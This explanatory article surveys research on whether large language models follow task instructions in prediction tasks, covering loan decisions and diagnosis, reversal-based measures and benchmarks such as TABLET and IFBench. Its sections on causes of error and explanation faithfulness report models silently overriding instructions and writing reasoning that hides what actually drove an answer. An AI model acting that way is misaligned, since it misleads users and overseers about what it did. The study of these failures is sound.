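# Faithfulness of large language models to task instructions: when models ignore or misapply explicit directions

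## What it means to follow an instruction in a prediction task

A large language model is a computer program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, and people now use them to predict outcomes and assign cases to categories, tasks once done with statistical methods. A bank might ask a model whether a loan application meets its policy, and an emergency department might ask which patients need a doctor first. The user describes the rule in words instead of gathering thousands of past cases and fitting a formula to them.

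The prompt is the text that the user gives the model, and the task instruction is the part of it that explains in words how to judge a case. Instruction faithfulness is the degree to which a model's outputs depend on the instruction in the way the instruction requires. A model trained on a great deal of writing about lending could produce sensible-looking loan decisions with no instruction at all, so such decisions are weak evidence that it applied a lender's rule. A model's prior expectation is the answer it would give from its training alone, and the difficulty throughout is to distinguish the effect of the instruction from that of the prior expectation.

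### From a case to a prediction

A bank may store a loan application as a row of numbers. The model receives it as a few lines of text, such as "monthly income: 5,000", "monthly debt payments: 2,100" and "years with current employer: 3". The user adds the instruction and asks for a label, a score or both. In the lending prompt from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI systems, the model has to decide whether to approve the loan and choose an interest-rate tier from 1 (the best rate) to 5.

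The model gives a numerical score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get a prediction, one can let the model write an answer and search the text for the label, or compare only the permitted labels and take the one with the highest score. If $z_c$ is the score for label $c$ and $C$ is the set of permitted labels, the second method predicts $\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} z_c$. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) use this method for multiple-choice and sentiment answers in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. It always gives a valid label, so it records "approve" or "deny" even when the model would have written "I can't make credit decisions".

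### How models learn to take instructions

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it most of its knowledge, but a pretrained model is essentially a "completion machine", as Huang and colleagues (2023) put it in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference training adjusts it towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

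*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Forty contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such responses. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs from the model. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and then tuned the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes later variations on this method,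 including some that do without a separate reward model and others that use a model to evaluate answers against a written list of principles.

Instruction tuning may not change a model very deeply. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who compared models before and after tuning and found that most of the change was in stylistic words, such as connectives, while the knowledge in the answers came from the untuned model. If that is right, an instruction-tuned model keeps most of its prior expectations but learns a new way of answering.

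The user can also add demonstrations (examples with their answers) to the prompt. Researchers call a prompt with demonstrations few-shot and one without them zero-shot. Demonstrations often help, but they make it harder to tell whether the instruction influenced the model's answer.

### A lender's rule, taken apart

Suppose that a lender writes the following instruction. Each part asks for something different, and a model can follow one part while missing another.

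| Part of the instruction | The lender's wording | An output that does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Deny any application in which monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of monthly income. Approve the rest if payment record and employment are good on balance. | Approval for an applicant at 42 percent |
| Category definition | Employment is good if the applicant has spent at least two years with the same employer. | Counting a nurse's employment as good after 18 months in a new job |
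| Weight on each input | Count the payment record twice as heavily as employment. | Denial of an applicant with a spotless record because of a short job history |
| Information to leave out | Disregard the neighbourhood of the property. | A different answer when only the neighbourhood changes |
| Answer format | Answer with one word: approve or deny. | A paragraph of advice |

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four models on mortgage applications from American public records. The models received eight details of each application and a list of nine standard reasons for denial, and had to give a decision and the reasons in a fixed two-line format. One version of the prompt added that the make-up of the neighbourhood must not influence the decision. That version still included the share of minority residents, so to follow the instruction the model had to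 disregard a figure in its input.

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria from a 50-page lending policy. A model turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 rules for checking applications. It then checked each rule separately and returned one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information, or manual review required. Here "compliant" also covers cases in which the rule does not apply, which is not quite the word's ordinary meaning. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning could therefore return the wrong verdict even if it understood the policy perfectly.

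### Three senses of faithfulness, and accuracy

Suppose the model denies the applicant with debt payments of 2,100 on an income of 5,000, or 42 percent. The lender's rule requires a denial, but the model may have either applied the rule or denied because 42 percent looks high by the standards of its training text. If the lender raises the limit to 45 percent, the debt rule no longer excludes this applicant, and a faithful model approves if the payment record and employment are good. An applicant at 20 percent should get the same answer under both limits. Instruction faithfulness is defined by how outputs depend on the instruction because a single answer could match it by luck.

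A model can follow an instruction faithfully and still predict inaccurately. A loan prediction is accurate if the applicant who gets a "yes" goes on to repay, but the lender's rule may be bad at identifying such applicants. In that case, a faithful model would reproduce the lender's mistakes, and a model that ignores the rule could be more accurate. The scoring method can also make faithful answers count as inaccurate. Farajidizaji and Raina told models to give an incorrect option but scored the answers against the correct ones, so a model looked accurate exactly when it disregarded the instruction.

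Researchers also use "faithfulness" for agreement with a source document. The grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a summary sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. A model that misreads the applicant's income as 2,500 fails by this standard, even if it then applies the 40 percent rule correctly to that number. Huang and colleagues call this kind of failure "context inconsistency" and distinguish it from "instruction inconsistency". Their example of the latter is a model that, told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, replies that the capital is Paris, which is true but doesn't follow the instruction. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps the same distinction. The two failures overlap when the instruction is to report what a document contains, because misreporting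 the document also breaks the instruction.

The third sense concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which is faithful if it includes what drove the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints to the prompts, such as a suggested answer. Where a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model acknowledged it in its reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. A model could therefore deny a loan because of the neighbourhood but cite the debt ratio, and a lender who read the explanation would conclude that it had followed the instruction. A model can also apply the rule correctly but explain it poorly. Explanations may offer clues about whether a model followed an instruction, but they cannot replace a test of it.

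### Why an output may not match the instruction

If the lender's rule requires a denial and the model returns "approve", the error has at least five possible causes, which require different fixes.

The model may be unable to do the task. Working out that 2,100 is 42 percent of 5,000 is trivial for a large current model but not for the very small ones that people run on their own hardware. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the smallest model Farajidizaji and Raina tested (0.8 billion parameters) got under 9 percent right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 97 percent. When the small model breaks the 40 percent rule, bad arithmetic is enough to explain it.

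An instruction may also be ambiguous when applied to a particular case. Voboril's prototype found 11 of 13 known policy exceptions in 11 real applications, and both misses involved some ambiguity. One application ended with a list of covenants (conditions that bind the borrower) from a previous loan, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the new one. In the other, the model correctly recognised an exception but returned "compliant" because the application already disclosed it. Voboril counts this as a miss, which seems right given how the prompt defined the verdicts, though a human checker might have made the same choice. The model returned "manual review required", the verdict for cases that need human judgement, in 2 of 396 checks.

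Sometimes a model can do the task and the instruction is clear, but the model falls back on its prior expectation and produces the output that training alone would have produced. For example, a lender with unusual clients might set the debt limit at 60 percent and still get denials at 50 percent, because most writing about loans treats 50 percent as too much. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects instructions that conflict with training habits, including requests for code without comments and for deliberately wrong answers. It attributes the difficulty of producing wrong answers to post-training data, which generally require correct answers and rarely include requests for wrong ones.

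A model may also refuse openly. The lender then has no prediction, which is a nuisance, but nobody will mistake the refusal for one.

The remaining possibility is a silent override, in which the model departs from the instruction without telling the user. This overlaps with falling back on a prior expectation, which models also seldom disclose. The term is most useful when the model can do what the instruction asks but post-training has pushed it towards something else. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this cause from errors of knowledge or reasoning. If the lender's instruction contained a criterion that safety training discourages, the model might drop it and return only "approve", and the lender could not tell from that word whether the model had overridden the instruction or made an arithmetic error.

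### Do models use the meaning of an instruction?

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. To test the model on a type of task, they left every dataset of that type out of the tuning. The resulting model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Tuning without natural-language instructions produced substantially smaller gains on new tasks, so the instructions mattered during training. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction tuning made performance on new tasks worse.

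Better scores on a new task do not show that a model uses the meaning of the instruction, however. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models do this, using more than 30 prompt templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task properly, some described a different task ("is this a sports news?"), and some contained an irrelevant remark, such as a tip on boiling fish flakes for stock. Models learned from a handful of examples just as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. With no examples, T0++, an instruction-tuned model, reached 78 percent accuracy both under a proper instruction and when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time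 and scored 52.7 percent.

The choice of answer words mattered far more. In one comparison, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered accuracy by about 22 points. Models often scored higher on a nonsensical question answered with "yes" or "no" than on a proper instruction that required "cat" for one answer and "dog" for the other.

Webson and Pavlick considered whether the models lacked competence at the task or ignored their prompts altogether, but neither explanation fits well. The models reached good accuracy, and their results varied with the type of template, with the worst results when they were given only the sentence pairs. A more charitable reading is that two sentences side by side already suggest the task, so a model that guesses what the user probably wanted will look robust to bad wording. Even if so, such guessing does not help a lender whose instruction is deliberately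 unusual. The few-shot results are also weaker evidence than the zero-shot ones, since labelled examples can teach the task regardless of the instruction. T0++, the largest instruction-tuned model and the one tuned on the most datasets, was the only one whose zero-shot scores separated proper instructions from every kind of bad one. Webson and Pavlick's warning of an "illusion of instruction following" seems fair for the models of 2021.

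Later results are more mixed. Slack and Singh (2023), in *TABLET*, reversed the logic of a written rule and found that about half of two models' predictions stayed the same. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy when only the style of the option labels changes, with a drop of about 30 percent for Roman numerals in one comparison. Yet removing the instruction lowered scores further, so the instruction had some effect.

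Larger models appear to follow simple instructions much better than smaller ones. Farajidizaji and Raina told models to pick a wrong option on reading-comprehension questions that each model could answer correctly. The smallest model still picked the correct option about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for the largest. But Zahraei and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful than smaller ones of the same family when summarising a document whose claim contradicted what the model had learned in training.

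## How faithfulness is measured

The usual test of a predictive model is accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Accuracy cannot show whether a model applied an instruction, because the model's prior expectation often gives the same answer as the rule. If the two agree for 95 of 100 applicants, a model that ignores the lender's 40 percent rule still scores 95 percent. Only its answers for the other five could show that it ignored the rule, and nobody knows in advance which five applicants those are.

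Models can also make very different decisions with similar accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone can make them look nearly interchangeable. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five models the same 600 German credit applications, half of them good risks and half bad. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of the applicants as good risks and was 52.5 percent accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 percent as good risks and was 48.3 percent accurate.

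Testers can measure faithfulness by changing the instruction, keeping the case the same, and checking whether the prediction changes as it should. The number of predictions that should change depends on the edit. If raising a rule's debt limit changes the correct decision for 6 of 100 applicants, a faithful model changes 6 predictions and a model that ignores the edit changes none. This difference is hard to detect unless the tester looks at the six applicants separately. A reversed instruction, such as "approve the applications that this rule would deny, and deny the rest", changes the correct answer in every case, which makes the difference between following and ignoring it as large as possible.

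### Measures for a reversed instruction

For each case $i$ of $N$, let $y_i$ be the answer that the original rule requires, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction under the original instruction, and $\hat{y}'_i$ its prediction under the reversed one. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

The agreement rate, which Slack and Singh used, is the share of cases with the same prediction under both instructions:

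$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

This metric does not require knowing the right answers, so a lender could compute it on undecided applications. A model that perfectly follows both instructions scores 0.

Non-standard accuracy compares the predictions under the reversed instruction with the original answers:

$$\text{non-standard accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_i = y_i]$$

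Despite the name, a high value is bad. Farajidizaji and Raina report this measure but prefer another, because a model can also get a low non-standard accuracy by being unable to do the task. Their instruction-following failure rate (IFFR) includes only the cases that the model gets right under the usual instruction:

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}' = y \mid \hat{y} = y) = \frac{|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}'_i = y_i\}|}{|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}|}$$

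The difference matters for weak models. Farajidizaji and Raina told their smallest model to return twice the right answer to 180 arithmetic problems, which it mostly could not solve. On the problems it could solve, its IFFR was 60.7 percent. Across all 180, it gave the undoubled answer only 14.8 percent of the time, which makes its compliance look decent. The IFFR is not very precise, however, because only about 16 problems count towards it.

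Compliance is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer the reversed rule requires. With two labels and no invalid outputs, it equals 1 minus non-standard accuracy.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model predicts decisions on 100 loan applications and gives the answer the original rule requires in 80 of them. When the rule is reversed, 52 of its predictions stay the same, made up of 48 that were correct under the original rule and 4 that were incorrect. The other 48 predictions change, of which 32 were originally correct and 16 were incorrect.

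| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the original rule | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Wrong under the original rule | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Agreement is 52/100, or 52 percent. IFFR is 48/80, or 60 percent.

Non-standard accuracy is the share of predictions under the reversed rule that match the original right answer. Of the 100 predictions, 48 were right before and did not change. Another 16 were wrong before and changed, and because there are only two labels, they now match the original answer. Non-standard accuracy is therefore (48 + 16)/100, or 64 percent.

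Compliance with the reversed rule is therefore 36 percent. Judged by the original rule, 32 predictions changed from right to wrong and 4 were wrong all along, and these 36 are the only answers that follow the reversed rule.

The agreement rate scores 20 of the 100 cases misleadingly. It counts the 4 unchanged errors as failures, although they comply with the reversed rule, and the 16 changed errors as successes, although they violate it. A comparison with three hypothetical models, each also right in 80 cases under the original rule, shows how much this matters.

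| Behaviour under the reversed rule | Agreement | IFFR | Non-standard accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every earlier prediction | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flips every earlier prediction | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| The worked example | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |

The non-standard accuracy of the model in the example suggests that it still leans towards the original rule's answers, although its agreement score looks like random guessing. A fair coin would match the original answer in 64 or more of 100 cases only about three times in a thousand.

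### Reassigned definitions

An instruction that sorts cases into many categories has no clear opposite. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead reassigned the definitions in a codebook, the document that defines the categories, to different label names. For example, a codebook for news reports might attach the definition of a rally to the name "march". A model that applies the codebook should then label a report of a rally "march".

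If $c_i$ is the category that human coders chose for text $i$, and $\pi(c_i)$ is the category whose name its definition now carries, then

$$\text{definition adherence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_i = \ell_{\pi(c_i)}]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the name of category $j$. Mishra and colleagues sort every output into four groups: it matches the reassigned definition, the original label, some other valid label, or no valid label at all. They used ten different reassignments with 1,000 documents per dataset and reported how much the results varied, which is wise because some pairs of names are much easier to confuse than others.

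The measure assumes that the human coders applied the written definitions. If they did not, a model that follows the codebook more closely than they did loses points. The four groups also record only which answer the output matches, and a model could give the answer that the definition requires without applying the definition.

### Weights on several inputs

Reversal is not much use for an instruction such as "count the payment record twice as heavily as employment". No single decision can show that a model followed it, so the tester has to estimate the model's cue weights (how strongly each input moves its predictions) from many decisions. Weller and Barkett adapted a method that psychologists developed for human judges. They fit a logistic regression to the decisions:

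$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of input $k$, put on a common scale so that the weights $\beta_k$ are comparable, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Weller and Barkett use the ridge version of the regression, which penalises large weights and so keeps the estimates stable. They fit one set of weights to the organisation's past decisions and another to the model's, and compare the two by cosine similarity:

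$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert \, \lVert\beta_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if the two sets are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The same formula works with weights taken from a written rule. For payment record, employment and neighbourhood, the lender's instruction corresponds to weights of (2, 1, 0). A model with weights of (1, 2, 0) reverses the emphasis on payment record and employment but still has a cosine of 0.80. A model with weights of (2, 1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.91, even though it uses the neighbourhood, which the lender told it to disregard. A model can therefore seriously violate the instruction and still have a fairly high cosine, so anyone concerned about a particular input should check its weight directly.

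Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights. A model whose decisions barely depend on the inputs can get a perfect score if its weights are in the right proportions.

Fitted weights are only a summary of behaviour. When Weller and Barkett fitted the regression to 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, it separated violations from non-violations with a score of 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the weights evidently left out much of what influenced the judges. For language models, the estimates seem repeatable, at least in one setting. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to the decisions of models that choose the better of two answers, and checked whether two halves of the same model's decisions gave the same weights. The reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, while the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.609.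 The differences between models were therefore much larger than the noise in the estimates.

### Chance, repetition and invalid answers

Random answering gives about 50 percent agreement in a task with two equally common labels. Slack and Singh found median agreement of 52 percent for one model and 49 percent for another, and suggested that the models may rely too much on what they learned in pretraining. That may be right, but the figures alone can't distinguish a model that still follows its pretraining from one that can't apply the new rule consistently. Measuring compliance with the new rule would help, because an inconsistent model should comply about 50 percent of the time and a model that follows its pretraining much less often.

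Chance agreement is much higher when one label dominates. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of predictions with label $c$ under the two instructions, unrelated predictions agree at a rate of $E = \sum_c p_c q_c$. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 5.5 percent of applicants as good risks. A model that approved that share at random under each instruction would agree with itself about 90 percent of the time ($0.055^2 + 0.945^2 \approx 0.90$). Cohen's kappa, which Weller and Barkett report as a secondary measure, corrects for this with $\kappa = (A - E)/(1 - E)$, where $A$ is the observed agreement. In this example, kappa would be close to zero.

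Definition adherence scores should also be compared with chance. On a dataset with eight categories, Mishra and colleagues found that one model's adherence averaged 10.75 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing evenly among the eight names.

A tester also needs to run the original instruction twice. Many models choose their tokens partly at random, to a degree that depends on a setting called the temperature, so some predictions change even when the prompt does not. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, generally uses a temperature of 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If two identical runs agree on only 85 percent of cases, a tester should not attribute every later change to the reversed instruction. Slack and Singh used a temperature of 0 for both models in their reversal test,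 so repeated runs should have been almost identical. The new instructions therefore probably did change about half of the predictions, though not necessarily in the right direction.

With more than two categories, a random permutation of the labels may leave some of them in place. Four of the six ways to arrange three labels leave at least one where it was. A faithful model should keep its answer for the labels that don't move, so agreement overstates the failure. Mishra and colleagues avoided this by using only derangements, permutations in which every label moves.

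With more categories, a model can also be wrong in more ways. Of the outputs that Mishra and colleagues collected for reports of political violence in Pakistan, 21 percent matched the original label, 13 percent matched the reassigned definition, and most of the rest matched neither. Someone who counted only matches to the original label would have concluded that the model followed the new codebook in nearly four out of five cases.

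Invalid outputs, such as refusals, can distort all of these measures. If 20 of the 48 changed predictions in the worked example were refusals, agreement would still be 52 percent, but the model would have complied in fewer cases than the two-label arithmetic implies. Dropping refusals from the total also distorts the result, because a model that answers only the easy cases then looks more faithful than it is. It is safest to count invalid outputs separately, as Mishra and colleagues do. In their tests, about 1 percent of outputs were invalid with 8 or 12 categories, and 8.6 percent with 49.

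Comparing only the permitted labels rules out invalid answers but hides refusals, while searching free text for a label can match it inside another word. Slack and Singh noticed that a search for "yes" also matches "eyes", a risk with medical cases, so they had ChatGPT answer with a full phrase ("The answer is yes").

### Small changes of wording

Results can depend heavily on how the tester phrases the unusual instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina wrote three versions of each instruction. For sentiment, one told the model to classify the text and return the opposite sentiment, another split this into two steps, and the last told it to identify the correct label and output the incorrect one. On 197 financial news sentences, a 9-billion-parameter model had a mean IFFR of 57 percent across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A spread that wide is possible only if the model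 obeyed one wording almost perfectly and disregarded another in more than four cases out of five, so a tester who tried only one wording could have concluded that the model nearly always follows the instruction or that it rarely does.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how sensitive 46 models are to small changes to a prompt. They started from IFEval, a widely used 2023 test with 541 prompts and 25 kinds of requirement that a short program can check, such as a word limit. For each prompt they made nine "cousin prompts": three that only rephrase the original, three that add a compatible requirement, and three that slightly alter the requirement or the task. A request for at least 400 words might become one for around 450.

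Their measure, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes all $k$ prompts in a group:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{passed}(y_j) = k\Big]$$

Here $y_j$ is the response to prompt $j$, and a model's score is the average over all groups. GPT-5, the best performer, passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts but passed all ten prompts in only 78.4 percent of groups. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest relative drop, 61.8 percent, falling from 58.0 to 22.2. One version of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on the groups of ten.

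Part of these drops would occur even if the wording made no difference, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. A model that passed each prompt independently 95.9 percent of the time would pass all ten about 66 percent of the time ($0.959^{10}$). GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Rephrasing alone also lowered the pass rate less than the other changes did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4 percent of groups, compared with 86.5 percent for the extra requirements and 88.7 percent for the altered ones.

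A user who writes one prompt wants that prompt to work, and small edits can unexpectedly affect whether it does. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the requested length in steps of ten words and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail.

A lender testing whether a model follows a rule can usefully reword the rule as well as reverse it. The model's predictions should change when the rule's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. Passing the rewording test proves little by itself, because a model that ignores the rule would also pass.

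### Checks of format and length

IFEval belongs to a larger group of tests that check whether the output has a required form. A program can count words or look for a keyword, so scoring takes little effort and leaves little room for disagreement. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) used twenty prompts to compare 256 models in one day.

However, developers can train their models on the same few requirements. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that many leading models scored over 80 percent on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, and suspected that the models had overfitted to its 25 kinds of requirement. They built IFBench, which adds requirements of 58 new kinds to 300 prompts from real users. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. IFBench has a strict score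 and a loose one, which tolerates extras such as an introductory line. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50 percent.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3 percent, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9. Artificial Analysis runs 294 of the questions five times each, which should keep a lucky run from deciding the order. Other leading models scored lower in figures that Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, published in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 77.1 percent, GPT-5.5 had 75.9, and three Claude models had between 54.3 and 58.6. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of model ability. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from that ranking because it no longer separated the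 best models well enough, which is a little surprising given the spread in May. The company still tests new models on IFBench.

A model can score high on these tests while ignoring the substance of an instruction. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their extension of it grades how well a model does the task itself. A model that answered "deny" to every loan application would always pass a check for one-word answers. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a conflict between form and substance in a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A model can satisfy the checker by writing a useless recipe.

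Reversal tests have a different weakness. A model can work out its usual answer and then flip it, and Farajidizaji and Raina tell it to do so in some of their wordings. A lender's model could get a low IFFR this way while basing every decision on its prior expectation instead of the 40 percent limit. The lender could detect this by moving the limit and checking only the applicants who fall between the old and new values, if there are enough of them.

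## Prediction rules that contradict what the model expects

TABLET (Slack and Singh, 2023) is a benchmark of 20 tasks for comparing how faithfully models follow instructions when they make predictions from tables of data. In ten of the tasks, the model reads a patient's symptoms and decides whether a particular disease belongs in the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them. The other ten come from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, and include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a customer will cancel a contract, and whether a borrower is a good risk.

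### How the rules became text

For each disease, Slack and Singh collected three descriptions of its symptoms, two from health websites for the public and one from the Merck Manual, a reference for clinicians. They added a sentence telling the model to include the disease if the patient's symptoms were similar.

They also generated instructions from the data by fitting a simple classifier to a task's training cases, writing its logic into a template, and having GPT-3 reword the template as a short paragraph. One kind of classifier was a set of if-then rules, each with one condition. For contract cancellations, the resulting instruction was that customers on a month-to-month contract have a 74 percent probability of leaving and that everyone else will stay.

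The other kind used prototypes, which are descriptions of a typical member of each class. If $\mu_c$ is the average of the training cases in class $c$, the classifier assigns a new case $x$ to the class with the nearest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{c} \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert$$

GPT-3 wrote that people who earn more than $50,000 tend to have more education, do managerial or specialist work, be married, and work at least 45 hours a week. This description loses much of the classifier's precision. For example, the classifier's formula gives an answer for an unmarried manager with a degree who works 35 hours a week, but a reader of the description has to judge which group that person belongs to.

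Slack and Singh checked that the generated paragraphs matched their templates, but not that they were true. Under one prototype instruction for Ebola, the model should include the disease if the patient has *not* travelled abroad in the past four weeks and leave it out otherwise. This is backwards for most patients in the world. An instruction from the if-then rules contradicts it, giving Ebola a probability of 100 percent after foreign travel and 50 percent otherwise. So some of the "original" instructions in TABLET already conflicted with what a model would have learned about medicine.

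### Instructions made the predictions better

Slack and Singh scored predictions by F1, averaged over the classes. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) and $R$ is recall (the share of true "yes" cases the model finds). The baseline was the same model given the same patient record but no instruction.

With no demonstrations, the collected medical descriptions raised F1 by 20 percent for Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, and by 10 percent for ChatGPT. With four demonstrations, the gains were 44 and 13 percent. The paper's abstract presents these larger figures as zero-shot results, but they come from the four-demonstration experiments. ChatGPT was tested with only one random draw of demonstrations per task, so the increase in its gain from 10 to 13 percent may not be meaningful.

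In one example, an instruction appears to have corrected ChatGPT's answer. A patient had a cough, a runny nose and pain in both ears. Without an instruction, ChatGPT answered that whooping cough belonged on the list because these were common symptoms. With an instruction that described fits of rapid, forceful coughing, it correctly answered no.

The gains were also useful in practice, at least where data are scarce. XGBoost, a standard method for learning from tables, reached an F1 of only 0.38 with four labelled cases, compared with 0.68 for ChatGPT and 0.66 for Flan-T5 with an instruction and four cases. With the full training data, XGBoost reached 0.94.

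One of the favourable results, however, suggests that the model did not apply its rule exactly. With the generated instructions, Flan-T5 outscored the prototype classifiers from which they were generated by 33 percent on average, and the if-then classifiers by 91 percent. If it had applied the rules exactly, it would have made the same predictions as the classifiers and received the same scores, so it must have drawn on something else, presumably what it learned in training. Slack and Singh count this as a benefit, since the model generalised beyond the logic in its instructions.

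### What the reversed rules showed

To test faithfulness, Slack and Singh took six of the tasks (Boerhaave syndrome, epiglottitis, bronchiectasis, heart disease, breast cancer and wine) and permuted the class labels among the prototypes. For example, the description of a typical patient with epiglottitis would then be labeled "no". They generated ten new instructions per task this way and compared predictions under the new and original instructions. The median agreement rate was 52 percent for Flan-T5 and 49 percent for Tk-Instruct, another instruction-tuned model of the same size.

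A model that followed both instructions would score near 0, while one that ignored them would score much higher than 52 percent, but probably not 100, because the reversed instructions also had new wording. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, measured how many predictions change when the rule stays the same. They gave seven models 3,481 rows from ten datasets and rewrote the prompts, sometimes keeping all the information needed for the decision and sometimes deleting part of it. The table gives the share of predictions that changed for the three ordinary language models among the seven.

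| Change to the prompt | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt sent again) | 13.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Instructions paraphrased | 15.4% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Row written as sentences instead of a list of values | 17.5% | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| Answer options renamed A, B and so on | 18.2% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Description of the task deleted | 20.1% | 7.2% | 15.5% |

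GPT-6 Luna ran at a temperature of 1, which explains why it often changed its answer to an identical prompt. Paraphrasing changed 6 or 7 percent of the other two models' predictions. If Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct were about as stable as those two, the reversal accounts for most of the changed predictions in TABLET, and neither model was ignoring its instructions. That stability is far from certain, since both models date from 2022 and may have been much more sensitive to wording. Slack and Singh had ten wordings of each original instruction and could have obtained the right baseline by comparing the predictions under two of them.

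The last row of the table shows that, without a task description, Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer as it did with one in 93 percent of cases, and its average F1 barely changed. On well-known datasets, this model apparently gets most of the information it uses from the column names and the possible answers.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the model gives each answer, so rates of 52 and 49 percent do not necessarily mean that the predictions were unrelated. If a model answered "yes" for 20 percent of patients under both instructions, unrelated predictions would agree 68 percent of the time. If the reversed rule raised that share to 80 percent, they would agree only 32 percent of the time. The median also does not show how much the effect varied between instructions. Every reversed instruction may have changed about half of the predictions, or some may have taken almost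 full effect and others almost none.

The prototype paragraphs were vague, which probably also raised the agreement rate. When a patient fits neither description well, a reader has to decide some other way, and may give the same answer even if the descriptions' labels are swapped. Reversing the single-condition rules would have been a cleaner test because "month-to-month customers stay, all others leave" needs no interpretation.

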